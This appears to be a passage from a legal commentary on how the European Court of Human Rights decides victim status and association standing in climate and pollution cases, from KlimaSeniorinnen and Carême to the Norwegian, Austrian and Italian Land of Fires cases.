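In *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, Sefkow-Werner (2025) objects that the Court moved a question about the merits into admissibility. Courts normally examine the state's conduct before deciding whether someone has suffered enough for the state to be in breach. The objection has some force, although the Court had long required a minimum level of severity before Article 8 applied to pollution. The Court has now raised that threshold. In *Dzemyuk v. Ukraine* (2014), for instance, a potential risk from a cemetery near the applicant's house was enough for Article 8 to apply.

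### The threshold for the right to life

Article 2 has a separate threshold, a "real and imminent" risk to life. The women argued that they did not have to prove imminence, because it mattered only for the duty to take preventive operational measures and their complaint was about the regulatory framework. The Court nevertheless required such a risk for Article 2 to apply to any climate complaint.

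The Court took this requirement from cases in which the applicant had survived. In *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania* (2019), it said that it considers whether an activity by its nature endangered the person's life and whether the injuries appeared life-threatening. If the activity was dangerous enough, Article 2 can apply even without an injury. The Court placed climate complaints in this category, so people can in principle invoke the right to life before they are hurt.

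The threat to life must be serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and close both physically and in time. For climate change, the Court said that judges applying this test must consider the grave risk that the effects will become inevitable and irreversible, and the fact that they will probably become more frequent and more severe. This seems to allow the threat to be somewhat further in the future than in a case about a dangerous building, but the Court gave no number of years.

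The Court also connected this threshold to the high-intensity test. If an individual has qualified as a victim, the Court may assume that Article 2 applies when there is a serious risk of a significant decline in her life expectancy. An applicant who passes the test because of her failing health would then have little more to prove under Article 2, whereas someone who has suffered a loss in quality of life but not in life expectancy could rely only on Article 8.

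The four women's complaints under Article 2 failed because the women were not victims. In the association's case, the Court considered it "more questionable" whether Switzerland's failings had sufficiently life-threatening consequences. It left the point undecided because it could examine the complaint under Article 8.

### A former mayor and his town

The same judges decided the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Carême v. France* (2024) on the same day. Damien Carême had challenged French climate policy in the national courts, both on behalf of Grande-Synthe as its mayor and in his own name. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted the town's action but not his. He had relied on his home being in an area likely to flood by 2040, but the Conseil d'État considered the risk to him too hypothetical.

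He argued before the Strasbourg Court that his home could be in danger as early as 2030, according to Verfassungsblog (2022). He said the risk prevented him from planning his life there with peace of mind, and that its extent would depend partly on the government's success in fighting climate change. By the time of the decision, however, he had moved to Brussels. The Court explains in its questions and answers on the climate cases that he no longer lived in Grande-Synthe or in France and had no sufficiently relevant link with the town. The Court also saw no reason to depart from the Conseil d'État's view that the risk was hypothetical, according to a later Verfassungsblog article.

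Carême's move would probably have defeated his claim on its own, so the decision is weak authority against someone who still lives in a threatened house. In April 2024, the year 2040 was only sixteen years away, which is shorter than many mortgages. A resident with a detailed local flood forecast could point to a localised risk, a date and a probability, which are all factors the Court considers. She would still have to show that flood defences, insurance or a move to another house could not reasonably protect her.

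Carême also could not continue the case on behalf of Grande-Synthe, because Article 34 does not allow public authorities to apply. A municipality exercises public power, so the Court treats it as a governmental body however independent it is of the central government. The usual justification is that the Convention protects people from the state, and a town is part of the state. The rule also prevents a region or a city from applying to Strasbourg over any other danger that the national government has neglected. Grande-Synthe therefore had no access to the European Court, even though its case was admissible in France. Carême could in principle apply as an individual, but the risk to him was only hypothetical. The French government also argued that he had nothing left to complain about, because the Conseil d'État's ruling for the town had given him what he wanted.

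### Whether an applicant must be worse off than her own group

Kınık argues that the Court requires members of vulnerable groups to prove that they are "even more vulnerable" than the rest of their group. She finds the same requirement in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, a later case in which young people and members of the indigenous Sámi also failed the test. She thinks this is the wrong proof to require, because scientists mostly study how climate change affects populations. Epidemiologists can estimate how many more older women die during a heatwave, but attributing one woman's illness to emissions is much harder.

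This criticism fits Budry best, since the Court compared her with other older women and found nothing unusual. It fits the other three less well, because the Court rejected them on the ground that they could alleviate the effects of heat, and that standard does not depend on how badly other people are affected. If no reasonable measure could protect any of the residents of a small island from rising seas, they might all satisfy that standard without being worse off than their neighbours.

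Kınık also repeats a point from another commentator, Auner, that the Court assessed exposure and the need for protection together instead of separately. This gives future applicants little guidance. If the Swiss women failed because they were not exposed intensely enough, the next applicants will need to be more seriously ill. If they failed because protection was available, equally ill people in a poorer country, or in worse housing, might succeed.

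Sefkow-Werner wonders whether anyone can pass the test in practice. Eicke went further in his separate opinion, saying that nobody who complained of insufficient emission cuts was ever likely to prove a sufficient probability of harm to herself. He saw no significant difference between the new test and the one the Polynesians had failed in *Tauira*. He reasoned that if individuals could never succeed, the Court might have had grounds for an explicit exception to the usual rules. Instead it rejected these women for lack of evidence, implied that others might succeed, and relaxed the rules for associations anyway, which he called "the worst of both worlds". Sefkow-Werner replies that a ruling against all individuals would have gone beyond the case and could have left someone with a genuine claim unprotected. That seems right, because the Court loses little by leaving the possibility open.

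The Court answers its critics by arguing that any looser test would admit almost everyone. This is persuasive against a rule based only on membership of a high-risk group. The IPCC's list of those at highest risk from heat includes older adults, children, women, people with chronic diseases and people who take certain medicines. Women alone are about half the population, and counting risks from floods and rockslides would add other groups. The Court's argument is less convincing against a rule that also required medical evidence of personal harm, which would have admitted three of the four women without admitting everyone in Switzerland.

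Sefkow-Werner also questions whether a large number of victims makes a complaint an *actio popularis*. A danger may affect the rights of millions of individuals, and a court could still examine each person's own situation. She thinks the Court confused this with reviewing a policy in the abstract. In *Zakharov*, the number of people affected had not been an obstacle.

The concern about policy does not fully explain the difference in treatment either. A judgment for Volkoff Peschon would have required Switzerland to change its climate legislation, but so did the judgment for the association. Restricting individual claims does limit the number of applications the Court receives, and Sefkow-Werner suspects that the Court's workload was part of the reason.

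## Standing for associations after KlimaSeniorinnen

Until 2024 the Swiss association would probably have lost as well. The Strasbourg Court did not regard an association as a victim of harm that only human beings can suffer, such as illness or death. An association could help its members complain about harm to their own health, but it could not bring such a complaint on its own behalf.

### The older rule

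In *Asselbourg and Others v. Luxembourg* (1999), the applicants who complained about pollution from a steelworks included the association Greenpeace-Luxembourg, which had its registered office nearby. The Court held that an office near a factory did not make the association a victim of interference with its "home", because only natural persons experience such nuisances. The Court added that the association could at most represent its members or employees, as a lawyer represents a client.

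The Court explained the rule more fully in 2021, in a case brought by an association for the preservation of Yusufeli, a Turkish town. According to the decision's text on the legal website lagen.nu, the authorities had chosen a two-dam scheme that would submerge the town instead of a three-dam scheme that would not. The Court reasoned that an association is not normally a direct victim because the *actio popularis* is excluded and because only human beings can exercise certain rights, including the right to life and the right not to suffer inhuman treatment.

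This rule does little harm when a factory poisons a neighbourhood, because a neighbour can apply instead. It matters much more when the Court also turns away individual applicants.

### A dam in Navarre and a death in Romania

Two earlier cases had given associations a larger role. One was *Gorraiz Lizarraga and Others v. Spain* (2004), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. A planned dam at Itoiz, in Navarre, would have flooded three nature reserves and several small villages. Opponents founded an association in 1988 to coordinate resistance and defend the area before public bodies. The association challenged the project in the Spanish courts, and in 1997 the Supreme Court reduced the size of the reservoir enough to save Itoiz. But the regional parliament had meanwhile changed the rules on protected land, and in 2000 the Constitutional Court upheld the new law.

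Five villagers then applied to the European Court of Human Rights together with the association. The Spanish government objected that the villagers were not victims and had not exhausted domestic remedies. They had not been parties to the Spanish proceedings, but the Court accepted them as victims because their association had brought those proceedings to defend their interests. It reasoned that associations are sometimes the only way citizens can defend themselves against complicated administrative decisions. It also held that Article 6, the right to a fair hearing, applied to the association's lawsuit because the result would decide what happened to its members' property and way of life, but it found no violation.

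Only the five villagers in *Gorraiz* complained under Article 8, and the association did not claim a home or private life of its own. The case therefore allowed an association to act for its members in the national courts, but not to replace them in Strasbourg.

The other exception is *Centre for Legal Resources on behalf of Valentin Câmpeanu v. Romania*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2014. Câmpeanu was a Roma man with HIV and learning disabilities who had grown up in orphanages. In 2004, staff of the Centre for Legal Resources, a non-governmental organisation, visited the psychiatric hospital where he was living. According to ESCR-Net, an international network of human rights groups, they found him half-clothed and severely malnourished in a freezing side room, and saw nurses refuse to touch him. He died a few hours later, aged 18.

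Câmpeanu had no relatives and had never authorised anyone to act for him. The Court let the Centre complain on his behalf because of these exceptional circumstances and the seriousness of the allegations, and found a violation of Article 2. In later cases it also accepted associations acting for people who had been able to complain themselves while alive.

An association could therefore already bring a right-to-life case on someone else's behalf. But Câmpeanu was an identifiable man who had certainly been a victim, and he had already died.

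### Why the Court made a new rule

The Grand Chamber went further in the European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*. Its argument has five premises:

1. **Complexity.** Climate cases raise difficult questions of law and fact. They require money, expertise and coordination, and their outcome affects many people.
2. **Collective action.** An association may be the only means through which some people can defend their interests, as the Court had said in *Gorraiz*.
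3. **Environmental law.** The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental matters, gives associations wide access to national courts, and nearly all Council of Europe states have ratified it.
4. **Common concern.** Climate change is a "common concern of humankind", and its effects are not the concern of any one person or group.
5. **Intergenerational burden-sharing.** Those whom climate change will affect most have little influence on today's decisions, and delay may make the harm to them irreversible.

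The Court concluded that associations should be able to sue on behalf of people already affected by climate change or at risk from it, so that protection does not depend entirely on individuals suing for themselves.

The premises on complexity and collective action are persuasive, but they are not specific to the climate. Anyone challenging the regulation of a large technical system would also need experts and money. The argument from environmental law has more support. The Court surveyed national practice and found that associations generally had standing to bring environmental cases, and that in most member states they had at least a theoretical possibility of bringing a climate case. But it acknowledged that the Aarhus Convention does not cover climate litigation, and that the Convention exists to promote participation, whereas the European Convention protects individual rights. Only the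 premises of common concern and burden-sharing therefore tie the rule to climate change, and the Court has since relied on them in refusing to extend the rule to pollution.

### The three criteria

The rule applies to complaints that a state has failed to take adequate measures to protect individuals against the effects of climate change on human lives and health. An association has standing to bring one if it meets three criteria:

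1. **Lawful establishment.** It is lawfully established in the country concerned or has standing to act there.
2. **Dedicated purpose.** In accordance with its statutes, it pursues a dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people in that country. This may be limited to, or include, collective action against the threats from climate change.
3. **Genuine qualification and representativeness.** It is genuinely qualified and representative to act for members or other affected people in that country who face specific threats to, or adverse effects on, their lives, health or well-being from climate change.

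The judges consider why the association was founded, whether it is non-profit, what it does in the country, who its members are and how transparently it governs itself. They also ask whether granting standing would, on the whole, serve "the proper administration of justice", which leaves them considerable discretion.

The people an association represents do not have to be victims themselves. This is the most important difference from the older law, because an association can succeed even if none of its members would pass the high-intensity exposure test.

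The Court set no minimum size or age for an association, but some EU states do, according to a 2013 study it cited. Their laws variously require a certain number of members, several years of registration, proximity to the problem or support from a significant share of the population. A new group with forty members would not automatically fail in Strasbourg, though it might struggle to show that it was representative. A large conservation charity could also struggle if its statutes covered wildlife but did not mention people. A Swiss association that wanted to challenge German policy would need standing to act in Germany and would have to speak for people there.

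### How the Swiss association qualified

The Swiss courts had not examined the association's legal status or activities, so their judgments gave the Court little help. The Court relied on the following points.

| Requirement | What the association showed |
|---|---|
| Lawful establishment | It was a non-profit association under Swiss law |
| Dedicated purpose | Its statutes committed it to effective climate protection on behalf of its members, and it pursued this partly through legal action |
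| Qualification and representativeness | It had more than 2,000 members, all women living in Switzerland, with an average age of 73 |
| Proper administration of justice | The four individual applicants had not had access to a Swiss court |

The Court applied the purpose criterion generously. It described the association's statutes as concerned with reducing emissions and their effects on global warming, and the association as acting for the general public and future generations as well as its members. The link to human rights came mainly from the association's submissions to the Court, in which it explained that it wanted its members to be able to exercise their rights.

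The association's recent founding also did not count against it. *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025) reports that more than 1,000 women founded it in 2016, the year it first petitioned the Swiss government. People can evidently set up an association with a climate case in mind, as long as enough affected people join.

### What the association won

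The Court found a violation of Article 8 because Switzerland had not quantified its limits on national emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had missed its past targets. It left Switzerland to choose how to comply, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers.

The Court also found a violation of Article 6 § 1, which guarantees access to a court in disputes about civil rights. The applicants had mostly asked the Swiss courts for new legislation or regulation, and Article 6 does not entitle anyone to a court that can compel parliament to legislate. But part of their action concerned the 20% emissions cut that Swiss law already required. The Swiss courts had not engaged seriously with that part of the association's action or with the scientific evidence.

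The association was a victim in its own right under Article 6, because the Swiss courts had denied it a proper hearing, but only a representative under Article 8. *Victory for Swiss Senior Women for Climate Protection*, Greenpeace Switzerland's press release from the day of the judgment, blurs this distinction by saying simply that the association "has victim status".

The Article 6 ruling also helps people who complain about future harm. Article 6 normally applies only if the result of a lawsuit is "directly decisive" for a civil right, and in earlier environmental cases the Court had asked whether the danger was imminent. For climate cases, especially those brought by associations, it held that a lack of strict imminence should not by itself exclude a claim if the harm is "real and highly probable (or virtually certain)" without corrective action. An association could use this reasoning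 to complain about a distant but nearly certain danger, such as rising seas, but it would be much less useful for a disaster that might never happen.

### A claim based on the right to life alone

The Court left open whether the association could rely on Article 2. Wewerinke-Singh describes the Article 2 claim as "largely absorbed" into the analysis of Article 8.

An association that relied only on the right to life would probably still have standing. The criteria refer to threats to "lives" as well as health, and the Centre for Legal Resources had already won under Article 2 on behalf of Câmpeanu. The association would have more difficulty with the separate requirement of a "real and imminent" risk to life. Meeting the standing criteria is enough to make Article 8 apply, but the Court set out no equivalent rule for associations under Article 2.

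The judgment also leaves open whose life must be at risk. The Court might require evidence about particular members, which would restore much of the individual proof it had just excused associations from providing. Or it might accept statistical evidence that heatwaves will kill some members, even though nobody can say which. Such evidence would be strong for 2,000 women in their seventies and eighties and weaker for an association of students.

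The Court said that Article 2 cannot operate in the abstract to protect the population from every possible environmental harm caused by climate change. But it also said that Article 2 may extend to complaints about climate change, notably in circumstances like those of the Swiss case, because older adults are at the highest risk of dying from heat. This second statement is hard to reconcile with the Court's later doubt about whether Article 2 applied to the association's complaint.

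A careful association would therefore rely on Article 8 as well. The right that the Court recognised under that article covers serious effects on life, and the Court applies largely the same principles to the state's duties under both articles. An association that omitted Article 2 would lose a safeguard, however, because governments may suspend Article 8 in an emergency but may not suspend the right to life, except for deaths caused by lawful acts of war. Article 8 is also harder to use against a danger that would kill suddenly without making anyone ill beforehand, because there would be no evidence like that of the Swiss women, whose daily lives heat had already affected.

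### Judge Eicke's objection

Hösli and Rehmann (2024) call the decision in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* "near-unanimous", but Judge Eicke argued in his separate opinion that the new rule had created the *actio popularis* that the majority claimed to exclude.

He began with the text of Article 34, which requires an organisation to claim to be a victim itself, and the Swiss association was not a victim under Article 8. He accepted that the Court may sometimes make an exception, as it did in *Câmpeanu*, but only when important rights would otherwise go unprotected. The majority had not shown that they would, because it had left open the possibility of other individuals succeeding. The cost and complexity of climate cases did not persuade him either. They might justify letting associations act as lawyers for individual victims, he wrote, but associations could already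 do that.

His main argument was that the new rule makes it hard to say whose complaint the Court is hearing, other than the public's. Climate change affects an indefinite number of people, an association may represent people who are not its members, and none of the people it represents has to be a victim.

Eicke also foresaw problems with the requirement to exhaust domestic remedies, because some countries do not let associations sue. The majority answered that the Court may consider whether members or other affected people had access to a national court. In the Swiss case they had not, and the majority treated this as a reason to admit the association. Eicke feared that the Court would have to hear complicated scientific disputes as a court of first instance, which he thought it was poorly equipped to do. He noted that a Swiss report on its emissions under the UN climate treaties ran to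 297 pages, and that 21 experts had reviewed an earlier set of Swiss submissions. States might also feel forced to change their rules on standing, but Sefkow-Werner notes that the Swiss government announced in August 2024 that it would not expand associations' access to the courts in climate matters.

Judge Eicke would have preferred to deal first with access to a court. The Swiss government had not disputed that the four women were victims for that purpose, so the Court could have ruled on the Swiss courts' refusal to hear them without creating a new form of standing.

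### Inconsistency and the limits on who may sue

Academic critics have focused on the gap between the two tests. Sefkow-Werner points out that practical obstacles prevented Câmpeanu from applying, although he was legally a victim. The Swiss women did apply, but the Court rejected their complaints on legal grounds. It then found a violation of Article 8 without identifying anyone whose rights Switzerland had violated. She also sees a possible contradiction in setting such a strict test for individuals that associations need a separate route. Wewerinke-Singh cites other critics who object to confining the rule to climate change, since pollution can also affect other countries and future generations.

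Sefkow-Werner nevertheless defends the result. She suggests that the Court may have created a "second degree" of victim: people whose rights are affected by climate change but who can assert them only through an association. This group would be larger than the few who pass the high-intensity exposure test and smaller than the general public. Her reading explains the judgment, but the Court did not adopt it explicitly, and nobody knows how seriously a person must be affected to belong to the group.

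The more practical defence is that the criteria still exclude most would-be applicants. A concerned citizen cannot use the rule, nor can a company or a campaign group with no connection to the country. The association must speak for people there and show that it is qualified to do so. The barrister Claire Nevin argues in FTB Chambers' *Positive Obligations, Standing, and Victim Status in Klimaseniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024) that the rule will not lead to a flood of claims because it is confined to environmental and climate cases. The cost of long litigation is another barrier, since the Swiss case took more than seven years.

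These limits answer the charge that anyone may now sue, but they don't fully answer Eicke. One qualified association can still bring a country's entire climate policy before the Court, and the ban on *actio popularis* was partly meant to keep judges from reviewing general policy. Eicke pointed out that Swiss voters had rejected a new emissions law in a referendum in June 2021, less than three years before the judgment. Wewerinke-Singh offers a better reply, arguing that the Court's restraint after admitting the association eases the worry about the separation of powers, because it did not dictate a specific emissions target. The Court required Switzerland to quantify its emissions limits and act in time, but left the choice of measures largely to the Swiss authorities.

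## How later cases applied the two tests, in climate and in pollution

In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights applied both climate tests in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*. Six young people and two environmental organisations had complained that Norway licensed oil exploration in the Barents Sea without properly assessing how the oil would affect the climate. A chamber of seven judges rejected the complaints of all six individuals, admitted those of both organisations and unanimously found no violation. Nine months earlier, in a case about toxic waste in southern Italy, another chamber had admitted complaints from people who lived in the polluted area but refused to hear the associations that wanted to speak for them.

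### From an exploration licence to harm

Norway granted ten exploration licences in 2016. The two organisations challenged them in the national courts and lost in the Supreme Court in December 2020. In Strasbourg, the parties disagreed about whether exploration was linked closely enough to any harm to people. The facts seemed to favour the government because the licence holders had since given up all ten licences.

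The Court nevertheless found a "sufficiently close link", which it built up in steps:

1. **From exploration to extraction.** In Norway, nobody can extract oil without exploring first. Extraction needs further permits, but these do not break the chain of causation, because the whole purpose of exploring is to find oil to produce. The authorities had themselves estimated possible production when they opened the south-east Barents Sea.
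2. **From extraction to emissions.** Oil and gas extraction is Norway's largest source of greenhouse gases, at about 24% of the total in 2024, and burning fossil fuels is among the main causes of climate change.
3. **From emissions to people.** The Court had already accepted in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that climate change seriously threatens human rights. It does not require proof that the harm would not have happened but for the state's failure.

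The Court gave two reasons why the abandoned licences made no difference. First, people have a right to information about the environmental effects of a planned activity so that they can assess and avert the danger, and so that the authorities weigh the competing interests properly. This right is meant to prevent harm, so it applies whether or not the danger later occurs. Second, a licence holder's withdrawal does not close an area to the industry. Norway had already relicensed one of the areas from the 2016 round.

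This is probably the most useful part of the judgment for anyone complaining about future harm. In *Tauira*, the Polynesian islanders had to show why the French authorities' inadequate precautions made an accident probable, while the Norwegian applicants could rely on a causal chain that depended on oil not yet discovered and permits not yet granted. But the uncertain steps in that chain concerned geology and government decisions, and nobody seriously disputed that burning oil warms the planet. The precedent would be less helpful to a complainant whose danger depends on a disputed scientific mechanism.

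The link was also between the licensing procedure and harm to people in general. Each applicant still had to satisfy the test for individuals or the test for associations.

### Six young people without medical certificates

The six individuals were born between 1993 and 2001, lived in Oslo and were current or former members of Young Friends of the Earth Norway, one of the two organisations. Three identified as Sámi. Lasse Bjørn feared for the fish stocks on which the Sea Sámi depend, and described a crisis in 2020 when rain fell on snow and froze, so reindeer could not reach the lichen they eat in winter. Ella Marie Hætta Isaksen reported that the Tana River, which had long sustained her home municipality, was now closed to salmon fishing. Ingrid Skjoldvær said her worries about Sámi culture affected her decision about whether to have children.

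The Court accepted that warming threatened the traditional Sámi way of life, and it accepted data showing that Norway was already experiencing several of the effects the applicants described, including warmer seas and rain-on-snow events. But it wrote that it "cannot conclude" that the resulting hardships for the three applicants personally were of high intensity. It did not explain what hardship would have been enough. All three lived in Oslo, which may have counted against them, though the Court did not mention it at this point. A herder in the far north who could document losing animals to ice would have a better case than an activist who feared for herding in general.

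Most of the applicants also relied on the effect of climate change on their mental health or life choices. Mia Chamberlain described episodes of depression and climate anxiety and said she had at times missed school. The Court did not dismiss such conditions, but no applicant had submitted a medical certificate confirming a diagnosis and explaining its severity. Nor had they shown effects beyond those that "any young person living in Norway" with some awareness of climate change might experience.

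That comparison raises the same problem that Kınık identified in the Swiss case, because applicants must stand out from their own group. Medical certificates would have filled the gap in the evidence, but might not have satisfied the rest of the test. Like the Swiss women, the applicants also had to show that adaptation could not relieve their condition, and a government would presumably respond to a diagnosis of climate anxiety by pointing to treatment.

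### Two organisations admitted, and why they lost

The organisations established standing much more easily. Young Friends of the Earth Norway, founded in 1967, has more than 5,000 full members aged between 13 and 25. Greenpeace Nordic has no formal members. It acts for supporters and donors, whose number in Norway grew from about 3,000 in 2012 to more than 17,000 by the end of 2023. The Court accepted both as representative, so an association does not need formal members if it can show substantial support in the country.

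The Court was also lenient about purpose. Greenpeace Nordic's statutes commit it to exposing "global environmental problems" and advocating solutions for a green and peaceful future, and the passage the Court cited does not mention human rights. The Court looked at what both organisations did, including their lawsuits, and found that they had a dedicated purpose of defending people's rights. An environmental charity whose statutes don't mention human rights therefore has better prospects than the wording of the 2024 criteria suggests.

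Oddly, the Court held that climate change did not affect the six young people seriously enough for them to complain themselves, but allowed their own organisation to complain on behalf of its members.

On the merits, the Court said that states must assess a potentially dangerous activity before authorising it. The assessment must be adequate, timely and comprehensive, carried out in good faith and based on the best available science. For oil projects, states must at least estimate the emissions, including those from burning the oil abroad, and check whether the project is compatible with their obligations. They must also consult the public while all options are still open.

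Norway's process before 2016 fell short because officials had postponed much of the assessment of climate effects. But the Court held that Norway could correct this at the final stage, when a company needs approval for its plan to develop and operate a field. It relied on the Norwegian Supreme Court's statement that the authorities must refuse a plan if climate considerations require it, on a recent ruling by the court of the European Free Trade Association, and on an official assurance that future assessments would cover the emissions from burning the oil. It gave these more weight than the ministry's apparent approval of several projects without any such assessment. Because the organisations had complained early enough to influence the project, Norway could answer that it still had time to correct the shortcomings.

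The Court examined the case only under Article 8 and did not consider the right to life separately.

### Missing documents in an Austrian case

The European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria*, notified to the parties on 11 December 2025, is more useful as a guide to preparing a case than as a statement of principle. Three individuals and the environmental association Global 2000 had asked an Austrian minister to ban the sale of fossil fuels, starting in 2025 for solid fuels and in 2040 for aviation fuel. The minister replied that the Trade Act, on which they relied, gave her no power to do this, and the Austrian courts agreed.

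Peter Fliegenschnee, born in 1940, said that he had heart disease and had survived a heart attack and a pulmonary infarction. His account resembled those of the Swiss women, but he sent the Court no evidence for it. Klara Butz, aged 28, relied on the many years of warming she faced. The Court answered that even members of a particularly susceptible group must show that the effects on them personally reach a certain severity. Monika Jasansky, a farmer, complained that drought threatened her crops and livelihood. Her complaint about health failed because she had not identified any particular vulnerability.

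Jasansky also invoked the right to property under a separate protocol to the Convention. The Court said it had never applied that right to climate change. It did not decide whether the right could apply, because she had not produced reasonable and convincing evidence that a violation would affect her personally. A farmer who submits records of falling yields might therefore still succeed with such a claim. Lost income is easier to measure than a risk to health, but the farmer would still have to connect the loss to the state's failure.

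Austria had officially recognised Global 2000 as an environmental organisation, which requires at least 100 members and three years of activity. The Court accepted that this recognition normally showed that an association was lawfully established and had a dedicated environmental purpose. But Global 2000 had not filed its statutes or detailed information about its membership, so the Court could not tell whether it defended human rights or could represent the people at risk. The Court left its standing undecided because its complaint failed anyway.

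The association's complaint failed mainly because Article 8 does not entitle an association to a particular measure, from a particular minister, under a law of its own choosing. Austria's Environment Agency had projected that existing measures would cut emissions by 27% between 2005 and 2030 in sectors where EU law required a 48% cut. The Court accepted that finding but considered it insufficient for the association merely to cite it. Unlike the Swiss association, the association had not explained what was wrong with its country's overall climate legislation, and it did not claim to have tried any other remedy.

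Verfassungsblog's *High Thresholds and Wide Margins* (2026) seems right to conclude that the Court neither raised nor relaxed the requirements of *KlimaSeniorinnen*. According to ECHR Blog (2025), general evidence about emissions and climate risks is not enough, and individuals must also supply medical evidence of how severely they are affected.

### The other rejections and a man paralysed by heat

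Several climate complaints have failed with less attention. On 7 May 2025 the Court rejected *Uricchio* and *De Conto*, which were brought against Italy and 31 and 32 other states respectively. Both were decided by committees, three-judge panels that handle cases under settled law. The right-to-life complaints failed because the applicants were not victims. In July another committee rejected *Engels and Others v. Germany* because Article 2 did not apply. In the Norwegian judgment, the Court cites the two Italian decisions when explaining that, without medical evidence, it could not connect the applicants' psychological conditions with their complaints.

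*Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims* (Peters, 2026) attributes the growing number of rejections largely to the Court's restrictive reading of the victim requirement. The reading is certainly restrictive, but some of these cases are poor evidence of how restrictive it is, because an applicant who sends no proof of his heart attack, for example, would struggle under almost any test.

A better-documented case is that of Mex Müllner, an Austrian with multiple sclerosis, who complains that his country is doing too little to limit warming to 1.5°C. Heat disrupts the signals between his nerves and muscles. According to Bluewin's *Wie die Klimaseniorinnen*, a Swiss news report, he can hardly leave his flat above 25°C, and above 30°C he needs an electric wheelchair and is almost completely paralysed. The European Court of Human Rights announced in *Application alleging failure to take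 effective measures to meet climate-change commitments* (2024) that it had asked Austria to respond, but it had not ruled by summer 2026. In June, Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (2026) described the case as possibly the next major test of how the climate rules apply to individuals.

Müllner should have little difficulty meeting the first condition, high intensity of exposure, if his medical evidence matches these accounts. The second condition, a need for individual protection, is harder to meet because the Court found that the Swiss women could adapt to the heat. Müllner told AFP that he does not want Austria to install air conditioning in his home but wants a solution "that saves the world". A government lawyer could use that remark to argue that he is complaining on everyone's behalf. His better answer is that cooling his flat would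 ease the paralysis but still leave him shut inside, and isolation is a large part of his complaint. If the Court rejects even Müllner on this ground, that would support Judge Eicke's doubt that anyone could pass the test.

### National courts

National judges have begun to divide climate claimants in the same way. In February 2025 the Swedish Supreme Court refused to hear a class action by several hundred young people, known as Aurora, in the form they had brought it. The court set a very high threshold for individuals but indicated that an association meeting certain requirements might be able to bring a climate case. The District Court of The Hague heard a case about Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands. In September 2024 it turned away the islanders who had sued in their own names but let Greenpeace continue. In January 2026 it held that the Dutch state had breached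 the islanders' rights under Article 8 and discriminated against them.

In October 2024 the English High Court dismissed a challenge by Friends of the Earth, Kevin Jordan and Doug Paulley to the government's programme for adapting to climate change. The judge treated *KlimaSeniorinnen* as a *lex specialis*, a special rule for one subject that does not change the general law. Three months later the Strasbourg Court limited the rule on associations in much the same way.

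### Waste in the Land of Fires

From the late 1980s, people dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste across part of Campania, the region around Naples. Organised criminal groups were often responsible. Heavy metals and dioxin contaminated the soil, air and groundwater, and the area became known as the *Terra dei Fuochi*, the Land of Fires. From 2013 the Italian government issued decrees that eventually listed 90 municipalities as affected, partly because studies showed more cancer deaths there than in the past or elsewhere in Italy. About 2.9 million people, roughly half the population of Campania, live in the area, according to ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025).

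The European Court of Human Rights decided *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* on 30 January 2025. The applicants were residents with serious illnesses (mostly cancers), relatives of residents who had died, and five local environmental associations. *Individual vs. representative applications or environment vs. climate issues* (Sefkow-Werner, 2025) gives a detailed account of how the Court treated each group.

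The government argued that nobody had proved a causal link between the waste and the individual applicants' illnesses, and that people outside the listed municipalities could not be victims. Some applicants lived just outside them and replied that pollution does not stop at a municipal boundary. The Court admitted the complaints of residents of the listed municipalities and rejected the others. It considered the Italian authorities better placed to decide which areas were affected, and found too little evidence that the remaining applicants lived in polluted places. It also excused the residents from going to the national courts first, because those courts offered no effective remedy. Nine more applications failed because they missed the time limit.

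On the right to life (Article 2), the Court did not require the residents to prove that the waste had caused their own illnesses. They had lived in the area for a long time, with constant exposure to pollution known to increase the risk of life-threatening disease. The Court found this enough to establish a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk, which it also considered imminent. Blackstone Chambers quotes the Court's reasoning that scientific uncertainty about the effects on a particular applicant "cannot negate the existence of a protective duty". The Court held that Italy had violated Article 2 by failing to deal adequately with the dumping.

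The associations' founders and members lived in the affected municipalities, but under the rule from *Asselbourg* the associations were not victims themselves. The same rule defeated their complaint that the authorities had withheld information about the danger, since such information is meant to let people who live nearby assess the risk to themselves. The associations could not complain on their members' behalf either. The Court recognised only two exceptions, one for victims too vulnerable to apply, like Câmpeanu, and one for the "special considerations relating to climate change". Neither applied, because the members could apply, as some had done, and the case was "plainly not concerned with the issue of climate change".

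The Court did not object to the size of the group this time, although nearly 3 million people might meet the test it used. It accepted general statistics as sufficient evidence for the Italian residents, which it had not done for the Swiss women.

The ruling on uncertainty is also more generous than *Tauira*, but the two cases can be reconciled because the Court relaxed the proof of how a known danger affects a particular person, but not the proof that the danger exists. The danger was in doubt in Polynesia, whereas in Campania the waste was already in the ground, the state's own studies had found more cancer, and doubt remained mainly about who had become ill because of it.

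Because the applicants were ill, the question of whether a healthy resident could have complained did not arise. On the Court's reasoning, a healthy person who had lived there for years probably could have, because the violation rested on exposure to a risk. Someone who had moved in the month before would have a weaker claim.

The weakest part of the judgment is its reliance on the government's list of municipalities. Two neighbours on either side of a municipal boundary might breathe the same smoke, but only one could apply. The list was not exhaustive, and Sefkow-Werner points out that the Court treated it as decisive while also blaming the authorities for failing to investigate how far the pollution had spread. A government could limit the number of people able to sue it by listing too few municipalities.

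An official map may not always be necessary. In *L.F. and Others v. Italy*, a case about a foundry in the same region, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that people living within six kilometres of the plant were more vulnerable to illness. It held under Article 8 that the authorities had not done enough to protect them.

### Judges Krenc and Serghides

The chamber ruled against the associations by six votes to one. The Court's press release lists Judge Eicke, who had opposed the new rule in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, as a member of the bench (European Court of Human Rights, 2025). Two of his colleagues thought the distinction between climate change and pollution was artificial.

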